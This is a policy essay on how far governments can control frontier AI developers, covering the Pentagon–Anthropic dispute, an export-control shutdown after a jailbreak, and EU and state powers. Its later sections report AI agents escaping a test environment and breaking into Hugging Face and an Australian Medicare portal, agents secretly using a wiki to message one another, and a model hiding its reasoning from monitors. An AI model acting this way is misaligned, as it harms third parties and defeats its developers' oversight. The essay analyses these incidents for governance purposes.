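Local costs also account for much of the opposition. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, 65% opposed having a data centre in their community. When respondents gave their reasons in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry. CBS found that voters who thought AI did more harm than good were more likely to oppose a local data centre, but anger about a noisy data centre may also lead people to dislike AI.

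A town's vote against a data centre is weak evidence that its residents want less AI, because they can still use AI that runs elsewhere. Local bans may also do little to slow the race. Tom's Hardware reports that more than 300 bans had delayed only three developments, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while 38 gigawatts were due to open by 2027. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* adds that limits on new sites may let the owners of existing ones charge higher rents, which could enrich some of the companies that voters meant to restrain.

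The elections may matter more for how they affect officials' willingness to act. The new Congress will consider bills on safety standards, audits and shutdown powers, but lawmakers have not agreed on what to pass, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

### Threats that voters cannot see

What people want can differ from what is good for them. A supporter of the race could argue that voters will undervalue the danger of losing because they notice a nearby substation but don't see intelligence reports on Chinese cyber units. On this view, officials who have read the reports should sometimes overrule voters. Governments keep much of this information secret for good reasons, so voters can't easily correct the mistake.

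This is a serious argument, but it also applies to the danger of losing control of AI, which voters may overestimate or underestimate because few of them have read a developer's internal test results. In Politico's poll, 17% of Americans thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, which is hard to reconcile with how most people live and plan. Voters have not forgotten China either, since most respondents in CBS's poll wanted to stay ahead of it.

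Overruling the public also requires a government that people have reason to trust. In the AP-NORC poll, 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. Members of Congress who can read classified reports could check the administration's claims about China without making the reports public. Their findings would be more reassuring if they took no money from AI companies.

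Secret information can show how likely a rival is to win and what it might do next, but not how much citizens should mind the rival winning or how much risk to their own families they should accept to prevent it. Intelligence officers can't answer those questions any better than other citizens can, so a government that claims to race on the public's behalf has to ask the public.

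## The case that governments already have the upper hand

The public's wishes for AI matter little if its government can't make developers act on them. The simplest reason to think it can is that a frontier developer depends on the state for nearly everything it has.

A developer's most valuable possession is its model weights, and it relies on police and courts to stop employees and competitors from copying them. It needs permits to build a data centre, a grid connection to run it, and chips that have to pass through customs. Many of its researchers work on visas, and its executives, offices and bank accounts are mostly in one country. A government can withhold legal protection, permits, grid connections and visas, block chip shipments, and freeze bank accounts. As a last resort it can send armed officers to the developer's offices, and no developer has comparable power over a state.

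The firms a developer relies on also depend on the state. Cloud companies have many other businesses to protect, so officials who can't persuade a developer may still persuade the firm that runs its servers.

China has shown how quickly a government can act against a private company. In November 2020 its regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to start. It would have been the largest share sale in history. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had criticised the regulators in a speech a few days earlier.

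American officials can't act on displeasure alone. They need a legal power that fits, and a company can challenge them in court.

### The American powers

Congress wrote the U.S. government's main powers over AI developers for other purposes, such as keeping military technology from enemies and making factories fill wartime orders. These powers differ in how much control they leave to a company's owners.

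| Power | What officials can decide | What the owners keep |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | How the government itself may use a model | Everything else, including the right to refuse the contract |
| Supply-chain exclusion | Whether a company's products may go into sensitive government systems | Their private customers |
| Export licences | Which foreigners may have the technology | Their American business, at least in principle |
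| Defense Production Act | Whose orders come first, and what the company must report | Ownership, payment and most management decisions |
| Emergency economic powers | Which dealings with foreigners to block | Legal title to their property |
| Seizure | Everything | Compensation |

Of these powers, only seizure takes away ownership. The others are tools of soft nationalisation, and officials can combine them. A company that faced several at once could lose control of most of its important decisions while its owners kept all their shares.

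Contracts are the mildest tool, because a buyer needs no special authority to set conditions. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). How well this works depends on how much a developer wants the business. Anthropic's main agreement with the department was worth at most $200 million over two years, which by July 2026 was less than 0.2% of the company's annual revenue.

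Two statutes let the Secretary exclude a supplier as a supply-chain risk. Under section 3252 of the defence code, which goes back to 2010, he can keep a company's products out of national security systems if an adversary might use them to sabotage or subvert those systems. He must first consult procurement officials, conclude in writing that milder measures aren't reasonably available, and notify Congress. The statute gives him no power over other agencies' purchases or over contractors' unrelated business. The other statute, section 4713 of the procurement code, comes from a 2018 law on supply-chain security. A company excluded under it has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington for a review (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

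Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends listed technology abroad. It can also tell a single company, in a private letter, that a particular export now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce has sent these is-informed letters fairly regularly to firms selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. The letters take effect quickly and need no public notice. But export law concerns foreigners, so it is a poor fit for a danger that arises when Americans train or use a model at home.

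The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make firms accept government orders and fill them before others. Under some conditions, the president can also direct how scarce materials are shared out. The act also lets the government collect information about an industry, a power President Biden used in his 2023 executive order on AI to require developers to report large training runs and safety tests.

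It is less clear that the act can force a company to change its product. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale. A developer could argue that its usage restrictions are part of those terms, and that a model retrained to ignore them would be a different product. The government could reply that it wants the same software and that its own needs override a standard contract. Deliberately disobeying the act is a crime, but the maximum penalty is a year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

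The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency block transactions and freeze property. The emergency must involve a threat that comes largely from abroad, and the property must involve a foreign interest. The president could use the act to stop a developer from taking a Gulf state's money or serving customers in a hostile country. It would be much harder to use against an American company's work for American customers. The act also exempts the exchange of information, and judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked Trump's attempt to ban TikTok in 2020. A developer would probably claim the same exemption for a model's answers.

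Finally, the state could take a developer over. The Constitution allows the government to take private property for public use if it pays just compensation, and Washington ran the country's railways from the end of 1917 to 1920 on roughly that basis. But a president generally needs authority from Congress. When Harry Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he lacked the power to do so. A takeover would also be expensive, since OpenAI's investors were considering a valuation of $1.4 trillion in September 2026. Taking only a copy of the weights might cost less, but the government would still need people to run and improve the model, and it can't take employees the way it can take property.

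### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the government tried several of these powers on Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of War had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department accepted these terms for a long time. It granted the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and signed the $200 million agreement in July 2025.

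That autumn the department asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Amodei told officials that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address. The department believed that the law already limits what soldiers may do, and that no supplier should have a veto over military operations.

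On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

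Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Department of War and other agencies that relied on it up to six months to do so. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Hegseth signed a formal designation on 3 March.

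Within about a week, the Treasury, the State Department, Veterans Affairs and several other federal agencies had obeyed, either cutting off Claude or beginning to remove it. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and the company estimated that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue that year.

The pressure did not produce the contract Hegseth wanted, and officials kept trying to get it after they had designated the company. In a memo on 2 March, Emil Michael, an under secretary of the department, called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. Two days later he emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

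Anthropic never dropped its two restrictions, so by the definition of leverage the government failed. But the department didn't need Anthropic to give in. Hegseth had told Amodei that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The government might have pressed much harder if Claude had been the only model that could do the job. The government may also have influenced other companies, since trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment.

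### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had used both supply-chain statutes. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California suspended Trump's ban, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation, and her final ruling on 27 August went further.

Lin, writing for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising them, and had denied it a chance to respond before they acted. She also found that Hegseth had gone beyond section 3252 and skipped steps it requires. She left the department free to buy from whomever it liked, but not to impose sweeping penalties on a company for its opinions.

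Much of the government's case rested on Michael's warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it can't. It hands over a finished model that doesn't change afterwards, and it can't access that copy or see what military users type. To update Claude, it has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before use. The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model before delivering it. That is technically possible, but any developer could do the same.

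The lawyers also retreated from the broadest part of Hegseth's announcement. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they told the court that defence contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department.

The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, reached a different result on the section 4713 designation. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. In a passage quoted by MeriTalk, it gave little weight to "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" compared with the danger of judges managing military purchases during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

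The majority thought the legal test depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic openly trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so officials could reasonably fear that it would refuse something they considered authorised and necessary. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

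The department can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the ban across the rest of the government remains unlawful. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

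The department has a reasonable argument about reliability. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank founded by former Trump officials, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a product that operations depend on. A commander has good reason to avoid software that might not carry out an order. That justifies choosing another supplier, but it doesn't justify telling every defence contractor to stop dealing with the company.

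The appeals court's reading could give the government a powerful tool if it stands. All the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests. Anthropic warned in its petition that a law meant for hostile foreigners would now apply to almost any government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

### The order of 12 June

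The government got much more from Anthropic with a single export-control letter. On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations to find and fix software flaws. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had informed officials about the Fable release several times and they had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

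Amazon's researchers then found a way to jailbreak Fable 5, or get around its safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on 11 June during a call with the White House about something else, and officials referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Fortune (2026) reports that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of every developer's frontier models. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

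Accounts of 12 June differ. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours that morning trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said that a phone call at 1 p.m. gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) quotes a source as saying that Anthropic had not heard of such a threat before. Both accounts could be true if the morning's discussion was about a jailbreak and nobody had yet called it a national security threat.

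The models were still up when the 90 minutes ran out. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordering it not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence and threatening criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. He didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's report, carried by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had resisted an informal demand, but it obeyed the legal order in less than five hours, and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

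### Why Americans lost access too

Lutnick's letter banned only foreign nationals, but it included those inside the United States. Under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in California can count as exporting it to that person's home country. The ban therefore applied to a Canadian engineer in Anthropic's office as well as a customer in Toronto.

Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. Many customers also reach Claude through other software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for affected businesses, points out that a company's internal tools or automated agents may send requests to a model on behalf of foreign staff. The developer may not know who is behind such a request. Anthropic could be sure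 of complying only by turning off both models for everyone. Its older models remained available.

An export rule thus worked as a domestic shutdown, largely because Anthropic's systems could not reliably check nationality. The government might not get the same result again, because a developer that could do so could respond to an identical letter by cutting off foreigners and continuing to serve Americans.

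### Whether the danger justified it

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said other public models could find the same flaws. It later reported that several less capable models had identified the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the report's one demonstration of an attack. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and had seen the report, told Axios the government's response was "way out of line" with it.

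This is fairly strong evidence that this jailbreak did little harm, but Anthropic ran the tests itself and had much to gain from the result. Officials could also have been worried about what might come next. Fable 5 used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had restricted because of the model's hacking abilities, and researchers had got past one of Fable 5's safeguards within two days. A source familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic could have avoided the order by pausing access or fixing the problem instead of dismissing it.

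### How the controls ended

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions and to its own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). This was a very direct form of soft nationalisation, because a cabinet member was deciding which customers could use a private company's product.

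OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on the same day to a short list of government-approved partners, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported. Officials had asked it to limit the release, and it agreed without a public order like the one Anthropic received. OpenAI would have had reason to cooperate even before 12 June, but the government's treatment of Anthropic probably made refusal look riskier. One person familiar with the events told Axios that the result was a "de-facto licensing regime".

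Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July. It had trained an additional safety filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. Anthropic listed what it would now do for the government:

- give designated agencies earlier access to its most capable models, and to their safeguards, before a broad release
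- tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- provide staff and computing power for joint security research
- help to develop a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

Lutnick's letter of 30 June cited similar commitments from Anthropic, including help with release procedures for future models, according to Cyber Security News (2026). He reserved the right to impose licensing again if the company failed to meet them. Four weeks earlier, under the executive order of 2 June, officials could only invite developers to share their models before release.

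### Doubts about the law

The order worked before anyone had established that it was lawful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, identifies the two grounds Lutnick gave. One was a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a power to require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching a hostile country's military intelligence services.

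Both raise problems. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In official opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also advised companies that letting someone use software over the internet is not an export if the software itself isn't transferred. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought existing law didn't cover it. The rule on military intelligence applies only to particular countries, such as China and Russia, but Lutnick applied his ban to citizens of every country except the United States.

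Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick some of these questions on 18 June. They also asked whether Commerce had consulted and given public notice, as the law requires before it controls an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026).

Anthropic had its own objections to the order but complied and negotiated. A customer with employees in Canada sued instead, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Complying made commercial sense, since fighting the order might have kept Anthropic's best models offline for months. It also let officials get what they wanted with a doubtful legal theory. Companies that depend on the government's goodwill may obey many orders that a court would overturn.

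### Suspicion of retaliation

The order came less than four months after the Pentagon dispute, so some people suspected that officials were punishing Anthropic again. Just Security noted that it was unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic's models. Two months later, Lin found that the government had retaliated against the company in February, which makes the suspicion more reasonable.

There is also evidence against it. The warning came from one of Anthropic's investors, not from the Pentagon, and several other companies were worried too. An official told Axios that no other model had reached Mythos's level, and that any model that did would have to go through the administration. The request to OpenAI two weeks later is consistent with this. Motives were much easier to prove in February, when Trump and Hegseth publicly attacked Anthropic's politics and attitude. Officials could have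 had mixed motives for the June order, because they were alarmed about cyber attacks and also had less patience for Anthropic than they would have had for another company.

### What officials have not tried

The June order is the best evidence that Washington can move fast. Washington went from a warning to a nationwide shutdown in about a day, and Anthropic was one of the most valuable private companies in the world. But the order only concerned access. Lutnick didn't tell Anthropic to stop training, delete the weights or stop its American employees from using the models internally.

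Those omissions matter because a model can cause harm before any customer uses it. A ban on customer access would not have prevented the 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's own AI agents. To stop internal use, officials would have to know about it and be able to check that it had ended. It is easy to check whether a public release has ended, because anyone with an account can see whether the model still answers.

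Anthropic was also an unusually cooperative target. While it complained about the June order, it wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair, transparent process set out in law. It lost less than three weeks of sales from two models and kept the rest of its business.

Those who think governments have the upper hand can argue that open resistance would be worse for any company than complying. Executives who ignored a lawful order could go to prison. Their cloud providers, banks and chip suppliers probably wouldn't join them, and few employees would want to work for a company that was defying the law. This argument is persuasive when officials know what a developer is doing and have time to go to court. It doesn't show what would happen if the developer hid the work, or thought a few more weeks of it would be worth the penalty.

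### Powers in Europe and the American states

The European Union has a standing power that Washington lacks. Its AI Act imposes duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models in Europe, wherever those companies are based, and the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

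The law already sets out these powers, so a developer would have less room to argue that officials had invented them for the occasion. But the Commission could only keep a model off the European market, and couldn't stop its developer from training a successor in the United States. It has been able to use these powers for only a few months, and recalling a leading American model would test how much political conflict with Washington it would accept.

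American states regulate developers mostly by requiring disclosure. Under a California law that took effect in January 2026, the largest developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Lawmakers removed a requirement for independent audits before passing the law, so officials still depend heavily on what developers choose to tell them. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027.

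The penalties are small for companies of this size. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which a developer with $65 billion in annual revenue earns in about eight minutes. A European fine of 3% of revenue would cost the same company almost $2 billion.

States also risk a fight with the federal government. In his December 2025 order, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A developer that wants to resist California may therefore have federal support.

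## The case that governments are losing their hold

A government can lose control of AI developers even if it keeps all its legal powers over them. Its officials may learn of a danger too late, or depend on the companies too heavily to punish them. They may also take months to reach a decision while AI research advances within weeks. Washington's June 2026 order to Anthropic succeeded quickly, but officials relied on a tip from Amazon to learn of the problem, so the case doesn't settle whether governments can control developers.

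### Who knew about the break-ins

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models escaped an isolated environment where OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack. They were inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face stopped them and announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert. On 20 July staff found evidence that their own agents were responsible, and the company said so publicly a day later. Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, report that Hugging Face had called the FBI before OpenAI alerted it.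 An OpenAI spokeswoman said their report contained several inaccuracies but didn't specify them.

In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The team traced the attack to OpenAI, but Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion a week earlier. According to Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, OpenAI had also had a warning in late May, when its staff noticed that models in testing were reaching the open internet. The company later conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

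The other break-in happened earlier, on 18 June, but came to light later. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, during a review of billions of past test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed a public address for cyber security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

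| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents get in | 11 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI finds out | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | About 20 July | 10 September |
| Had the victim already noticed? | Yes | No |
| The public learns that OpenAI's agents did it | 21 July | Late September |

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He also agreed that the Medicare break-in "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

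For about eight of the 12 weeks between the Medicare break-in and the email, OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done. For about four more, it knew but didn't tell Australia. A law requiring immediate reports could have prevented only the second delay. In this respect, the case was worse than what people who fear that governments are losing control often picture, which is a developer that knows everything about its systems and tells officials nothing.

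### Reporting laws and evaluators on the inside

Australia intends to pass such a law and plans to introduce the bill in 2027. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that AI companies would have to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, meaning actions by an AI system that its users or developers did not intend. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told parliament they would welcome a duty to report break-ins by their agents. Both companies acknowledged that such reporting was currently voluntary.

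A company can avoid a duty to report incidents by not looking for them. The government's advisers suggested a separate offence for a developer that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from doing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. That would make it riskier not to look. Companies that report promptly could expect some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

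Embedded evaluators, which Amodei proposed in September, would go further. They are outside specialists who work inside a developer and watch training and testing as they happen. An evaluator at OpenAI could have learned in late May that models were reaching the internet and read the Medicare record on 12 August. She might still have missed both attacks while they were under way, because OpenAI's own monitoring missed them.

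An outside evaluator's usefulness to a government would depend on whom she could tell about her findings. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at nuclear power plants and can order a plant to shut down. An evaluator whom a developer hires under a confidentiality agreement might know just as much but be unable to tell officials. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit evaluators, but a company can withdraw such a promise when it becomes inconvenient.

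The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack shows why the terms matter. OpenAI gave two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, about 1,300 transcripts of its agents, and METR called this an excellent precedent. But OpenAI asked them to examine only 7–13 July, Forlini reports. That week was a sensible place to start because it included the attack, but it excluded the warning in May and a separate incident in which OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki to leave one another messages. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI stayed quiet about the wiki for weeks. The company acknowledged it on 5 September after a press report, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

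Four days later Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Altman that, according to the researchers who investigated the wiki, OpenAI had apparently known about it by June. He asked when the company had learned that its agents might have used other sites in the same way, why it hadn't disclosed those incidents, and whether it had limited what METR and Redwood could see. He gave Altman until 24 September to reply, but Altman could legally ignore the letter because it wasn't a subpoena.

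Blumenthal also raised a problem that better access alone can't solve. Developers monitor their agents partly by reading the reasoning the models write as they work. He wrote that OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, as "less monitorable" and had seen signs that the model hid its thinking when it knew someone was watching. If that trend continues, an evaluator could have every transcript and still not know what an agent was trying to do.

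### The shortage of experts

Public institutes can test how dangerous models are without relying on the developer's word. Britain's AI Security Institute found that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of those involved in the Hugging Face attack, were increasingly able to sustain long and complex cyber operations. OpenAI cited that finding in its account of the attack. But officials can't learn from such tests when a model is hacking.

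Australia wants its own AI Safety Institute to assess models independently. The head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" The people who can do this work are scarce, and developers can pay them far more than a ministry can.

The amount of material is another obstacle. In the week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data for signs of past incidents, partly with its own AI models, as Information Age reports. The review used around 7,000 specialised chips and cost more than $500,000 a day, or over $180 million a year at that rate. Few governments would spend that much to check one company, and those that tried would probably need a developer's models to read the data.

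However, a public institute doesn't have to repeat all this work. Tax inspectors can't audit every return, so they check a sample and penalise people who lie. Spot checks could work on developers too, as long as the inspectors choose what to check and the penalties are large.

### When a threat costs the state too

A state that relies on AI developers may know exactly what a company has done and still hesitate to punish it. A threat of punishment works only if the company believes officials would carry it out, and the threat becomes less believable the more the punishment would harm the state itself.

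Cybersecurity already depends on these companies. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release a model called Claude Mythos Preview widely because it was so good at finding software flaws. The company gave some critical-infrastructure providers access and committed $100 million to help them repair their systems. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that nobody in government could have compelled that decision or blocked a wide release. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March. The article argues that Washington's refusal to regulate the leading developers has left it "at their mercy".

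The military has similar difficulties. The six months that Trump allowed for removing Claude suggest how long officials thought a replacement might take.

The economy also gives an American president reason to hold back from regulating AI. According to Gray and Gary, investment in AI accounted for most American growth in early 2025, and the Associated Press reports that Trump sees the industry as driving the stock market. If a president announced tough rules for every developer, share prices might fall immediately. Voters would notice the loss in their pension accounts, but they might never know about an accident that the rules had prevented. Fear of falling behind China is another reason to hold back.

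Trump did carry out his threat against Anthropic, though, because the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI and other suppliers. A government that depends on an industry can usually still cut off one company, since that company's competitors will take over the work and investors can buy their shares instead. It is much weaker against all the companies together, or against one that makes something nobody else can. Unfortunately, singling out a company invites favouritism and revenge, while a general rule is fairer but harder for officials to impose.

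A developer could also threaten to withdraw its services. In June 2025, after Trump suggested cancelling the government contracts of Elon Musk's companies, Musk announced that SpaceX would start retiring the spacecraft that carries NASA's astronauts to the space station. He reversed himself within hours, but NASA had no American alternative in regular service. Withdrawing would be harder for an AI company that gives the Pentagon a working copy of its model, as Anthropic does. The company could still refuse to supply the next model, and it could immediately cut off an agency that uses its model over the internet.

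When Hugging Face staff tried to investigate the July attack, safeguards on closed models blocked their requests, so they used a Chinese model instead, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. Nobody had threatened to withdraw access, but the episode shows that customers can be left without closed models' help in an emergency. It also suggests a limit to threats of withdrawal, because customers can switch to open-weight models.

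Smaller countries have less to bargain with. In 2021 Facebook blocked news in Australia for several days in a dispute over a law that would make it pay publishers, and the government amended the law. Australia now wants American developers to invest there, and Altman sent Kwon to the October inquiry instead of appearing himself. Yet the government also refused OpenAI and Anthropic an exemption from copyright law for training their models, and neither company has left Australia, a move that would give its competitors the market.

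Developers rely on others for chips and electricity, and Just Security calls this dependence the most promising means of control. Only a few firms make advanced chips and the machines that produce them, and a few cloud companies supply much of the computing power. A government could license the largest training runs, or require a risk assessment before a developer uses frontier-scale computing.

This is a good answer to the claim that states have nothing left to bargain with, but a weaker one to the concern that acting against a developer would do too much harm. Refusing a developer new chips wouldn't stop it from using the ones it already has, and cutting off its electricity would hurt the same customers, investors and agencies that officials were already reluctant to harm.

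### How fast AI research is speeding up

Laws take time to write, and developers claim that their work is accelerating. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so outsiders can't easily check them. Also in September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it meant a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

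The greatest worry is that each improvement in AI will speed up research enough to bring the next one sooner. A government that takes a year to respond would then fall further behind every year.

A simple calculation shows how far a figure like Anthropic's is from a tenfold speed-up. If AI does a share *f* of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, research becomes 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. With *f* at 26%, that is only about 1.35 times. A tenfold speed-up would require AI to do 90% of the work. This is a rough guide, because Anthropic's figure doesn't measure a share of working time, and researchers whom AI frees from one task can help with another. But it shows why the last few tasks that need people matter so much.

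There is also direct evidence against a loop so far. More than half of the 4–8 hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

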